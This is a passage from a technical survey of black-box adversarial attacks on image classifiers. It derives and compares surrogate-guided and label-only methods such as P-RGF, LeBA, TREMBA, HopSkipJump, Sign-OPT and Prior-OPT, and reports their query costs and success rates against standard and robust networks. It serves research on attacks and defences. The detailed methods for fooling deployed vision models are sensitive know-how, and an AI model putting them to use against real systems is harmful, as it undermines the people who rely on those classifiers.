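Cheng and colleagues combined the two sources of information in P-RGF, a prior-guided version of the random gradient-free method. It draws random directions that lean towards the surrogate's gradient. Let $v$ be that gradient scaled to length 1, and let $\alpha = v \cdot g / \|g\|$ be its cosine similarity with the true gradient $g$. If $\alpha$ is negative, the attacker reverses $v$. Each direction is then

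$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to $v$. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the directions lean. At $\lambda = 1$ every direction is $v$ itself. At $\lambda = 1/d$ the directions favour $v$ no more than uniformly random ones do.

To find the best weight, Cheng and colleagues measured the error of an estimate $\hat g$ after rescaling it as favourably as possible, since attacks use only its direction:

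$$L(\hat g) = \min_{b \ge 0}\,\mathbb{E}\|g - b\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 - \frac{(g \cdot \mathbb{E}[\hat g])^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2}$$

Divided by $\|g\|^2$, the last term is the squared cosine calculated earlier for uniform directions, so minimising this loss maximises the cosine.

For small $\sigma$, the distribution of the directions affects the loss only through their covariance matrix, $C = \mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$. The calculation is the same as for uniform directions, except that each direction's contribution to the estimate now averages $Cg$, its squared length averages $g^\top C g$, and the inner product of two independent contributions averages $g^\top C^2 g$. With $q$ directions, this gives

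$$L(\hat g) = \|g\|^2 - \frac{(g^\top C g)^2}{\left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right) g^\top C^2 g + \frac{1}{q}\, g^\top C g}.$$

Uniform directions have $C = I/d$, which gives the squared cosine $q/(d+q-1)$ again. The leaning directions have

$$C = \lambda vv^\top + \frac{1-\lambda}{d-1}\,(I - vv^\top).$$

Substituting this matrix and minimising over $\lambda$ gives the optimal weight in three cases:

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{d+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2dq - \alpha^4d(d+2q-2) - 1} & \text{if } \dfrac{1}{d+2q-2} < \alpha^2 < \dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

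In the first case, the surrogate's gradient is so poor that the attacker should search only in directions perpendicular to it. In the third, the attacker should use the surrogate's gradient as it is, without querying random directions.

For Inception v3 with 50 directions, the upper threshold is $\alpha^2 = 99/268{,}301$, or a cosine of about 0.019, and the lower threshold is a cosine of about 0.002. The 50 random directions alone give a cosine of 0.0137. With 1,000 directions, the upper threshold rises to a cosine of 0.086 because the queries alone provide more information.

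| Surrogate's cosine $\alpha$ | Optimal weight $\lambda^*$ | Cosine of the P-RGF estimate | Cosine of the best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0137 | 0.0137 |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.0146 | 0.0169 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.0163 | 0.0203 |
| 0.020 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0242 |
| 0.050 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0518 |

The 50 measurements make a surrogate with a cosine of 0.020 worse because of how P-RGF combines the two. Every direction has the same component along $v$, so every measured change includes the same contribution from it. The estimator multiplies that contribution by the whole direction, including its random part, which adds noise.

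The last column avoids this problem by using an alternative from the appendix of Cheng and colleagues, which makes an ordinary estimate from uniform directions, scales it to length 1 and averages it with $v$. If $\beta$ is the cosine of the ordinary estimate, the best weights give a squared cosine of almost exactly $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$, so the measurements always help. But at $\alpha = 0.05$ they improve the cosine by less than 4%, which hardly justifies 50 queries. The threshold of 0.019 therefore comes from biased sampling, although random directions add little under either method when the surrogate is well above it.

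### Measuring the surrogate's accuracy

The attacker does not know $\alpha$, but can estimate it with a few queries. The numerator, $v \cdot g$, is the directional derivative along the surrogate's gradient, which a forward difference measures with two queries. The denominator is the length of the unknown gradient. A random direction $w$ of length 1 satisfies $\mathbb{E}[(w \cdot g)^2] = \|g\|^2/d$, so if the measured derivatives along $S$ such directions are $m_1, \dots, m_S$, then

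$$\|g\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{S}\,\big(m_1^2 + \dots + m_S^2\big)}.$$

The length is a single number, so it takes far fewer queries to estimate than the direction. Cheng and colleagues used $S = 10$ and repeated the measurement only every ten steps, because the length changes slowly. If the loss is linear over the distances measured, estimating the length from ten directions gives a typical error of about 22%. With these settings, a step that relies on the surrogate alone uses about three queries on average, and a step that also measures 50 random directions uses about 53.

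The optimal weight improves each step separately, which may not be best for the whole attack. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps, but the surrogate may make a similar error at every step. Cheng and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start and agreed less with the target's as the attack went on, so the average $\lambda^*$ fell.

They tested P-RGF on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, no target class and a cap of 10,000 queries. The $\ell_2$ limit was $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, or 16.4 for Inception v3. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries over successful attacks:

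| Target | Random directions | P-RGF | Random directions, tiled | P-RGF, tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 97.7%, 1,309 | 98.1%, 745 | 99.1%, 910 | 99.1%, 649 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 331 | 100%, 372 | 99.8%, 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 673 | 99.6%, 265 | 99.7%, 429 | 99.6%, 232 |

Without tiling, the surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43% on Inception v3 and 61% on ResNet-50, which is in the same family as the surrogate. With tiling, the reductions were 29% and 46%, but the two priors still worked better together than separately. Adapting the weight $\lambda$ also helped. P-RGF needed more than 1,000 queries on Inception v3 when $\lambda$ was fixed at 0.05 or 0.5.

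### Other ways to combine a surrogate with queries

P-RGF still measures mostly random directions whenever the surrogate is not good enough to use alone. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) replaced all the random directions with surrogate gradients. It keeps the bandit attack's running estimate of the gradient, but at each step it tests the gradient of one randomly chosen surrogate, so the search stays within the space that the surrogates' gradients span.

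The gradients of a few surrogates span only a small space, which may miss most of the target's gradient. Yan and colleagues therefore used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get many different gradients from one surrogate. On Inception v3, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries, their attack failed on 1.1% of images and averaged 462 queries when it succeeded, compared with 4.2% and 887 for the bandit attack.

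LeBA, the method of Yang and colleagues, also changes the surrogate during the attack. It alternates between a transfer attack on the surrogate and a version of SimBA that chooses pixels more often where the surrogate's gradient is large. SimBA's queries also provide training data. If changing the image by $\Delta$ changes the probability that the target gives a class from $P$ to $P'$, the target's gradient $g$, here of the log-probability, must satisfy $g \cdot \Delta \approx \log P' - \log P$. LeBA adjusts the surrogate's parameters so that its own gradient $g_s$ fits these measurements, by minimising the average of

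$$\big(g_s \cdot \Delta - \gamma(\log P' - \log P)\big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ corrects for a difference in scale between the two gradients. A second term makes the surrogate's probabilities match the target's.

Yang and colleagues compared several attacks on the photographs that Cheng and colleagues had used, with the same limit, cap and surrogate. "LeBA, fixed surrogate" is their method without the training:

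| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (no surrogate) | 99.4%, 352 | 99.8%, 401 | 100%, 142 | 94.9%, 670 |
| Subspace Attack | 96.6%, 1,636 | 94.4%, 1,079 | 96.2%, 1,086 | 91.2%, 1,781 |
| P-RGF, tiled | 99.0%, 637 | 99.3%, 271 | 99.8%, 393 | 93.6%, 1,365 |
| LeBA, fixed surrogate | 99.2%, 296 | 99.9%, 187 | 99.9%, 166 | 95.8%, 555 |
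| LeBA | 99.4%, 244 | 99.9%, 179 | 99.9%, 146 | 96.6%, 514 |

Most of LeBA's advantage over plain SimBA, which averaged 875 queries on Inception v3, came from the transfer attack. That attack fooled the model on about half the images at the outset. Training the surrogate reduced queries by a further 18% on Inception v3. The improved surrogate also reduced the average on 1,000 new photographs from 183 queries to 151.

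Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, did better than P-RGF on every network except ResNet-50. LeBA's advantage over Square Attack was largest on ResNet-50 (2.2 times fewer queries) and disappeared on VGG-16. The figures may understate how well Subspace Attack performs, because Yang and colleagues had to adapt it to an $\ell_2$ limit and gave it only one surrogate.

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, objected that a surrogate's gradient describes the loss only near one image and can mislead. Their attack, TREMBA, learns which whole perturbations fool the surrogate. An encoder network compresses the image into a short vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ into a perturbation

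$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(D(z)),$$

which always stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Huang and Zhang trained both networks to fool the surrogate, then attacked the target by running NES on $z$ instead of on the pixels. This search has far fewer dimensions, and nearly everything in it is a perturbation of a kind that worked on the surrogate.

On MNIST, with a limit of 0.2 and a cap of 50,000 queries, TREMBA fooled one network on 98.0% of images at an average of 1,064 queries. NES on the pixels averaged 4,380 queries, or 2,113 when it started from an adversarial example made on the surrogate. P-RGF fooled the network on only 68.5% of images and averaged 16,135 queries. These averages include a penalty for failures. In theory, P-RGF should do no worse than random directions if it measures $\alpha$ accurately. But the theory covers only single steps, and a surrogate error repeated at every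 step could explain P-RGF's poor result.

BASES reduces the search space further. It combines the losses of several surrogates in a weighted sum, computes an adversarial example for the combination, and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weights. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran it with ten surrogates in *RobustBlack*, so it searched over only ten weights. It fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.1% of ImageNet photographs under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, less than a third of the usual 0.05.

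Two more attacks, GFCS and P-BO, also use a surrogate. GFCS steps along the gradient of the surrogate's loss and, when that fails, tries other directions computed from the surrogate. P-BO uses the surrogate's loss function as the initial guess in Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the values observed so far and uses that model to choose the next query.

### When a handful of queries is enough

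The lowest query counts come from tests in which the surrogate closely resembles the target. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of training data by attacking one CIFAR-10 network with surrogates trained on different sets of images. The last column, calculated from the others and rounded, counts each failure as 10,000 queries:

| Surrogates' training images | Dropout | Failures | Average over successes | Median | Average over all images |
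|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own 50,000 | No | 1.4% | 59 | 12 | 200 |
| | Yes | 0.2% | 111 | 14 | 130 |
| 10,000 others | No | 3.2% | 239 | 16 | 550 |
| | Yes | 0.3% | 212 | 22 | 240 |
| 2,000 others | No | 9.6% | 519 | 48 | 1,430 |
| | Yes | 0.3% | 392 | 60 | 420 |
| Bandit attack, no surrogate | – | 1.2% | 713 | 266 | 820 |

The attack averages 59 queries when the surrogates and the target share their training data, which an outside attacker can rarely arrange. When the surrogates are trained on 2,000 other images without dropout, successful attacks average nearly nine times as many queries, and the attack does worse than the bandit attack once failures are counted. Dropout makes up for most of this loss, so even weak surrogates can save queries. The experiment does not separate the effect of sharing data from the effect of the amount of data. Yan and colleagues attribute the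 improvement to surrogates that generalise better.

The medians differ much less than the averages. On most images, almost any of these surrogates gives a good enough direction within a few dozen queries. The averages differ more because of the minority of images where that isn't true.

Differences in architecture mattered little in these tests. Yan and colleagues used old, simple surrogates and still needed about half as many queries as the bandit attack on a 272-layer network, and a third fewer on a network designed by automated search. However, all of these networks were convolutional.

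*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested attacks on newer kinds of target model, with a cap of only 100 queries. One attack used for comparison, MCGAttack, trains a perturbation generator on several surrogates so it can adapt quickly to a new target. It succeeded on 82.6% of images against ResNet-50, averaging 4.2 queries per success. Against ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, it succeeded on 49.4%, averaging 30 queries per success. Its success rates ranged from 21% to 32% against two transformers and two state-space models, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

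Some of that drop may come from newer networks being harder to fool within 100 queries. AdvFlow, an attack in the same test that uses a model of natural images instead of a surrogate classifier, fell from 18.6% on ResNet-50 to 4.1% on Swin, a transformer, while MCGAttack fell from 82.6% to 23.8%. The average of 4.2 queries also excludes computing time. Song and colleagues report about 19 hours of preparatory training for MCGAttack and more than 17 minutes for each image.

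### Robustly trained targets

Early tests suggested adversarial training gave a target little protection from these attacks. LeBA fooled an adversarially trained Inception v3 on 98.9% of images, using an average of 355 queries instead of 244. Yan and colleagues attacked another version of Inception v3, trained with adversarial examples from a single-step attack, and failed on only 2.6% of images. Both tests used weak forms of adversarial training and generous perturbation limits.

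Djilani and colleagues repeated such tests on stronger defences with the limit of 4/255. On an image the size of Inception's, this allows an $\ell_2$ norm of at most about 8, half the limit in LeBA's test. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarial examples from PGD. TREMBA's success rate fell from 89.6% to 3.6%, and that of BASES from 81.1% to 2.8%. Giving both attacks four times as many queries did not close the gap. AutoAttack, a standard set of mainly white-box attacks, succeeded on 43.8%, so adversarial examples within the limit existed for many images, but the surrogates guided the search in the wrong directions.

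Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, fooled the same robust network on 16.1% of images, so in this setting a prior taken from ordinary networks was worse than no prior.

The choice of surrogate accounts for part of the failure. Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the robust surrogates differed greatly from the targets in architecture and size. Using robust surrogates raised BASES's success rate on a robust Swin transformer from 1.3% to 12.6%, compared with 8.7% for Square Attack and 26.0% for AutoAttack.

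Partial similarity to a surrogate can also weaken a defence. The model that ranked second in robustness against AutoAttack combined a robust network with an ordinary one. Several surrogate-based attacks, including BASES, fooled it more often than they fooled older adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary component made it resemble the attackers' ordinary surrogates. Their tests covered image classifiers but not multimodal models such as CLIP, which relates images to text.

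A robust surrogate is not a safer choice when the attacker knows nothing about the target. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, switching to robust surrogates reduced the success rate of TREMBA from 89.6% to 67.5% and of BASES from 81.1% to 17.9%.

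## 2017 to 2026: attacks that see only the predicted label

P-RGF and the other attacks that correct a surrogate's gradient need the target model's scores, because they measure how the loss changes along chosen directions. An attacker who receives only the predicted label cannot measure the loss. Each query shows only whether the image is adversarial, meaning that the model misclassifies it or, in a targeted attack, gives it the target label.

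### Where a label reveals a slope

Almost everywhere, a small change to the image leaves the predicted label unchanged. Gaussian noise with a smoothing radius of 0.001 moves a 299 by 299 image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.52, but its component along any single direction is typically only 0.001. If the image lies 0.01 from a flat decision boundary, the noise must be ten times its typical size in the direction of the boundary to cross it. No realistic number of noisy copies will include one with a different label, so the estimated gradient is zero.

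In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with the share of noisy copies of the input that received the target label. Estimating each loss value this way took many queries, which helps explain why their attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries.

On the boundary itself, about half of all small perturbations change the label. Suppose a model assigns one class where the three-feature function used earlier is above 0.3 and another class where it is below. The point $(1, 0.5, 0.4)$ then lies exactly on the boundary, and the gradient $(3, 2, -3)$ is perpendicular to it. A small step in a direction $v$ reveals whether $\nabla f \cdot v$ is positive or negative, though not how large it is:

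| Direction $v$ | Derivative | Answer | Answer times direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | + | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 8 | + | (1, 1, −1) |
| (1, −1, 1) | −2 | − | (−1, 1, −1) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 4 | + | (1, −1, −1) |
| Average | | | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |

The average has the right signs and a cosine similarity of 0.985 to the gradient, but it no longer shows that $x_2$ matters less than the other two features. When the directions are spread evenly over all orientations, this distortion disappears and the average points exactly along the normal to the boundary. An attacker can therefore estimate a gradient from labels, but must first find a point on the boundary and then stay close to it.

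### The Boundary Attack

Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published the Boundary Attack in December 2017. It follows the boundary without estimating its direction:

1. Start from an adversarial image, which can be random noise or, in a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class.
2. Add a small random perturbation, adjusted so that the distance to the original image stays the same.
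3. Move the result slightly towards the original.
4. Query the model, and keep the new image if it is still adversarial.

Each step takes one or two queries. The attack adjusts the size of its sideways moves so that about half remain adversarial, the proportion expected where the boundary is nearly flat. It doesn't use the information that rejected steps provide about the boundary's orientation. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, rate its query efficiency as relatively low. Later random-walk attacks use the results of earlier steps to choose new ones. Evolutionary (2019), for example, adapts the distribution from which it draws its steps.

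### Ray search

In 2019 Minhao Cheng and colleagues turned the label-only attack into a continuous problem with an attack called OPT. Instead of a point on the boundary, it searches for a direction $\theta$ from the original image $x$ in which the boundary is as near as possible:

$$g(\theta) = \text{the smallest } \lambda > 0 \text{ for which } x + \lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|} \text{ is adversarial}$$

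The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but the distance $g$ usually changes smoothly as the ray turns, so it has a gradient. An attacker can measure $g$ by binary search, starting with an adversarial point on the ray and a nearer point that is not adversarial. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it by a factor of 1,024.

OPT estimates the gradient of $g$ with random directions, as RGF does:

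$$\nabla g \approx \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^q \frac{g(\theta + \sigma u_i) - g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

Every term needs its own binary search, which has to be precise because its remaining error acts like the rounding error in finite differences.

Sign-OPT (2020), from the same group, keeps only the sign of each difference, which takes one query to find. The attacker turns the ray to $\theta + \sigma u_i$ and tests the image at the old distance $g(\theta)$. If that image is adversarial, the boundary is closer along the new ray and the sign is −1. If it still has its original label, the boundary is farther away and the sign is +1. The attack multiplies each direction by its sign and adds up the results to estimate the gradient. It then tries steps of several sizes in the opposite direction and measures the new distance.

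### Boundary search

HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright introduced in 2019, stays in image space and estimates the normal at a boundary point. One iteration has three stages:

1. Perturb the boundary point in $B$ random directions $u_b$ and record $\phi_b = 1$ if the result is adversarial and $-1$ if it isn't. With $\bar\phi$ as the average answer, the estimate is
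$$\hat n = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b - \bar\phi)\,u_b.$$
2. Move from the boundary point along $\hat n$, into the adversarial region. If the result isn't adversarial, halve the step and try again.
3. Run a binary search on the line from the new point to the original image to find a closer boundary point.

Subtracting $\bar\phi$ helps when the point lies slightly inside the adversarial region, where most answers are +1 regardless of direction. It serves the same purpose as subtracting $f(x)$ in a score-based estimate.

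The attack uses $100\sqrt{t}$ perturbations in iteration $t$, so the fourth iteration uses 200. The following counts assume 200 directions, ten queries per binary search and three trials of the step size:

| | Estimating the direction | Choosing the step and finding the boundary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2,000 | 30 | 2,030 |
| Sign-OPT | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| HopSkipJump, fourth iteration | 200 | 13 | 213 |

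A budget of 10,000 queries allows about 43 such iterations of Sign-OPT. HopSkipJump uses more queries for each successive gradient estimate, and these estimates alone would exhaust the budget after 27 iterations.

The two approaches estimate nearly the same thing. If the boundary is flat, the gradient of $g$ points exactly opposite to the component of the normal perpendicular to the ray, so a measure of one estimate's accuracy also applies to the other.

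### The price of one-bit answers

Ma and colleagues calculated that accuracy for a version of Sign-OPT with orthogonal directions. Let $u_1, \dots, u_q$ be these directions, each of length 1, and let $a_i$ be the component along $u_i$ of the true gradient scaled to length 1. The estimate $\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(a_i)\,u_i$ has length $\sqrt{q}$, so its cosine with the gradient is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}\sum_{i=1}^q |a_i|.$$

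Squaring the sum gives $q$ terms $a_i^2$, each with an average of $1/d$, and $q(q-1)$ terms $|a_i||a_j|$, each with an average of $2/(\pi d)$. The expected squared cosine is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = \frac{1}{q}\left(\frac{q}{d} + \frac{2q(q-1)}{\pi d}\right) = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right).$$

With exact slopes along $q$ directions, the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be $q/d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, and 200 directions, it is 0.042 with one-bit answers and 0.065 with exact slopes, corresponding to cosines of about 0.20 and 0.26. Matching 200 exact slopes takes 314 one-bit answers, and with many directions the ratio of one-bit answers to exact slopes approaches $\pi/2$, or about 1.57.

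Ma and colleagues describe Sign-OPT as sacrificing accuracy significantly, but for the same number of queries its estimates are far better than those from exact slopes. If an exact slope takes a binary search of ten queries, 200 queries yield only 20 slopes and a squared cosine of 0.0065, less than a sixth of what the one-bit answers give. The formula assumes that every sign is correct, but a poorly located boundary point makes some of them wrong.

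A factor of 1.57 is too small to explain why label-only attacks need so many more queries than score-based ones. Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 352 queries on Inception v3 under an $\ell_2$ limit of 16.4. Ma and colleagues ran the label-only HopSkipJump on the related Inception v4, and its average perturbation was still 20.6 after 5,000 queries. Much of the gap probably comes from the starting point. A label-only attack starts from a very different image and has to shrink the perturbation along a boundary that it must repeatedly locate, while Square Attack starts within the limit and can use the scores to measure its progress.

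### Searching fewer dimensions

The squared cosine is inversely proportional to $d$, so label-only attacks gain from smaller search spaces just as score-based ones do. QEBA (2020) is HopSkipJump with perturbations drawn from a space of $m$ dimensions, made up of enlarged small images, low-frequency patterns or principal components. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the normal and its projection onto that space, the expected squared cosine becomes

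$$\frac{\rho^2}{m}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right).$$

Reducing a colour image from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56 cuts the dimensions from 150,528 to 9,408, a factor of 16. If the smaller space captures a quarter of the normal's squared length, the squared cosine rises fourfold. Achieving the same increase without the reduction would take about four times as many queries. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes a successor, NonLinear-BA, that generates perturbations with a trained neural network, such as an autoencoder, instead of a fixed set of patterns.

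*GeoDA* (2020) also searches low-frequency patterns, but its main assumption is that the boundary curves so little near ordinary images that it can be treated as flat. The closest point on a flat boundary lies along the normal from the original image, so GeoDA estimates the normal, searches in that direction from the original image until it finds the boundary, and repeats the estimate there. It also works out how to divide a fixed query budget among the iterations. For flat boundaries, *GeoDA* proves a bound on the error of the normal estimated from a finite number of queries. The attack has no targeted version.

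### When estimating the normal pays

HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA use most of their queries to estimate the normal to the decision boundary. The SurFree paper argued in 2020 that an attacker could use those queries to try out directions instead. SurFree takes the plane through the original image, the current boundary point and a random direction, and looks in that plane for a boundary point closer to the original.

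The attack searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat, the line from the original image to the nearest boundary point in the semicircle's plane meets the boundary at a right angle. As *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains, lines from any other point on a semicircle to the two ends of its diameter also meet at a right angle, so the nearest point lies on the semicircle.

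*CGBA* (2023) uses the same semicircle but replaces the random direction with an estimate of the normal, and claims that its better results refute SurFree's argument. It also argues against searching in a straight line along the estimated normal. A limited budget and a curved boundary make the estimate inaccurate, and a straight line in a slightly wrong direction may give no improvement or miss a narrow adversarial region. The semicircle always crosses the boundary, because it starts at an adversarial point and ends at the original image, which isn't adversarial. Every point in between is also closer to the original than the starting point.

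A flat boundary shows how much this matters. Let $D$ be the distance from the original image to the boundary, $r$ the distance to the current boundary point, and $b$ the component of the normal along the new direction, which is perpendicular to the line between the original image and that point. The best point on the semicircle is at a distance $r'$ given by

$$\frac{1}{r'^2} = \frac{1}{r^2} + \frac{b^2}{D^2}.$$

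A straight search along an estimate with cosine $\gamma$ instead reaches the boundary at a distance of $D/\gamma$. With $D = 1$, $r = 20$ and 200 one-bit answers on a 299 by 299 image, the cosine is about 0.022. The straight search then reaches the boundary at a distance of about 46, farther away than the current point, while the semicircle reduces the distance from 20 to about 18.3. GeoDA reduces this problem by estimating in fewer dimensions.

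In *When does gradient estimation improve black-box adversarial attacks?* (2024), Enoal Gesny, Eva Giboulot and Teddy Furon compared the expected rates at which SurFree and CGBA reduce the perturbation. From these rates, they derived the minimum number of estimation queries per iteration at which CGBA should reach a smaller perturbation than SurFree with the same total number of queries.

The formula for the semicircle gives a simplified version of such a minimum. While the current point is still far from the nearest one, a random direction has an average $b^2$ of about $1/d$, and an estimate from $q$ labels has an average of about $(2(q-1)/\pi + 1)/d$. Suppose a random search uses $c$ queries per direction, and an attack that estimates the normal uses $s$ queries for the semicircle on top of the $q$ for the estimate. Estimation then achieves more per query if

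$$\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1}{q+s} > \frac{1}{c}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{s - c\,(1-2/\pi)}{2c/\pi - 1}.$$

With $s = 10$, two estimation queries are enough if random search also takes ten queries per direction. The minimum rises to 10 if random search takes three queries per direction and 34 if it takes two. Below 1.57, estimation never beats random search. In terms of query counts, then, random search has an advantage only if it needs very few queries per direction. Curvature may also favor it, because on a curved boundary a normal estimated with hundreds of queries is no longer accurate once the attack has moved far.

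Ma and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the average $\ell_2$ perturbations in untargeted attacks without a surrogate:

| Target | Attack | Estimates a gradient | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Triangle Attack | No | 27.2 | 25.9 | 23.7 | 22.1 |
| | SurFree | No | 51.7 | 38.5 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| | GeoDA | Yes | 29.2 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
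| | HopSkipJump | Yes | 75.4 | 44.5 | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| | Sign-OPT | Yes | 86.7 | 48.2 | 18.3 | 8.8 |
| ViT | Triangle Attack | No | 12.8 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| | SurFree | No | 28.2 | 19.0 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| | GeoDA | Yes | 18.9 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| | HopSkipJump | Yes | 37.8 | 19.4 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| | Sign-OPT | Yes | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

SurFree beats HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT at 1,000 and 2,000 queries but loses to both at 5,000. It never clearly beats GeoDA, which also estimates a gradient. Triangle Attack, which like SurFree searches over low-frequency patterns without estimating gradients, is the best of the five at 1,000 queries but hardly improves after that. The objection to gradient estimation therefore holds for budgets of roughly 1,000 queries and depends on which attacks are compared.

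In targeted attacks on Inception v4, the average perturbation after 20,000 queries was 15.6 for Evolutionary (the random walk that adapts based on its earlier steps), 16.3 for Sign-OPT and 19.5 for HopSkipJump. Evolutionary's was the smallest among the attacks without a surrogate.

According to *SoK* (2023), a critical survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, gradient estimation does better when the goal is to minimise the perturbation, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better within a fixed limit, especially an $\ell_\infty$ limit. RayS (2020), a label-only method for untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks, flips blocks of signs in the ray direction, much as SignHunter does with scores, and never estimates a gradient. *ADBA* (2024) needs fewer queries for this kind of search because it avoids exact binary searches. An attacker can compare two directions by testing both at the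 same distance. If only one of the two images is adversarial, its direction reaches the boundary sooner, and the attacker doesn't need to measure either boundary distance.

### Prior-OPT

Ray search can also use a surrogate's gradient, but an attacker cannot backpropagate through a binary search. Ma and colleagues therefore follow the ray to the surrogate's own boundary, at a distance $\lambda_0$, and take the gradient of the surrogate's margin there. The margin $h(\theta, \lambda)$ is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, and it is zero everywhere on the boundary. Turning the ray slightly changes the margin, and the boundary distance $g_s$ of the surrogate has to change so as to bring it back to zero:

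$$\nabla_\theta h + \frac{\partial h}{\partial \lambda}\,\nabla g_s = 0$$

The gradient of the distance is therefore proportional to the gradient of the margin, which takes one backward pass to compute. None of this requires queries to the target.

The attacker then has one surrogate direction $p$, whose cosine $\alpha$ to the true gradient is unknown, and $q-1$ random directions perpendicular to $p$. Prior-Sign-OPT, the simpler of two attacks that Ma and colleagues propose, uses one query per direction to find the sign of the gradient's component along it, then adds up the signed directions. The surrogate gets no more weight than any random direction. With 200 directions and a perfect surrogate, the sum's cosine to the true gradient would be only $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07, because the other 199 directions are perpendicular to the gradient.

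Prior-OPT spends its queries unevenly. It combines the random directions into a single direction $v$ using one-bit answers, then measures the slopes along $p$ and $v$ by binary search:

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta + \sigma p) - g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p + \frac{g(\theta + \sigma v) - g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,v$$

If $v$ has length 1, each direction gets the weight it deserves. A misleading surrogate has a slope near zero and almost drops out, and one that points the wrong way has its sign reversed. With ten queries per binary search, the estimate takes 219 queries instead of 200. Its expected squared cosine is

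$$\alpha^2 + \frac{1-\alpha^2}{d-1}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-2)+1\right),$$

which is the surrogate's squared cosine plus what the random directions add. P-RGF's biased sampling can make a good surrogate worse, and this method avoids that. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $q = 200$, the formulas of Ma and colleagues give these cosines:

| Surrogate's cosine $\alpha$ | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
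| 0.05 | 0.204 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
| 0.2 | 0.204 | 0.213 | 0.282 |
| 0.5 | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.530 |
| 0.9 | 0.204 | 0.152 | 0.904 |

Ma and colleagues compared their attacks with 11 others, including BBA and SQBA, which also use a surrogate but set its weight by trial and error. CGBA was not among them. The table shows average $\ell_2$ perturbations, with the best of the 11 chosen separately at each budget:

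| Target and goal | Queries | Best of the 11 | Prior-OPT, one surrogate | Prior-OPT, two | Prior-Sign-OPT, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, untargeted | 1,000 | 23.7 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 77.7 |
| | 5,000 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| | 10,000 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Inception v4, targeted | 1,000 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 |
| | 5,000 | 39.7 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
| | 20,000 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 10.8 |
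| ViT, untargeted | 1,000 | 12.8 | 42.8 | 26.5 | 46.2 |
| | 5,000 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| | 10,000 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| ViT, targeted | 1,000 | 43.2 | 54.3 | 53.4 | 53.9 |
| | 5,000 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 20.7 |
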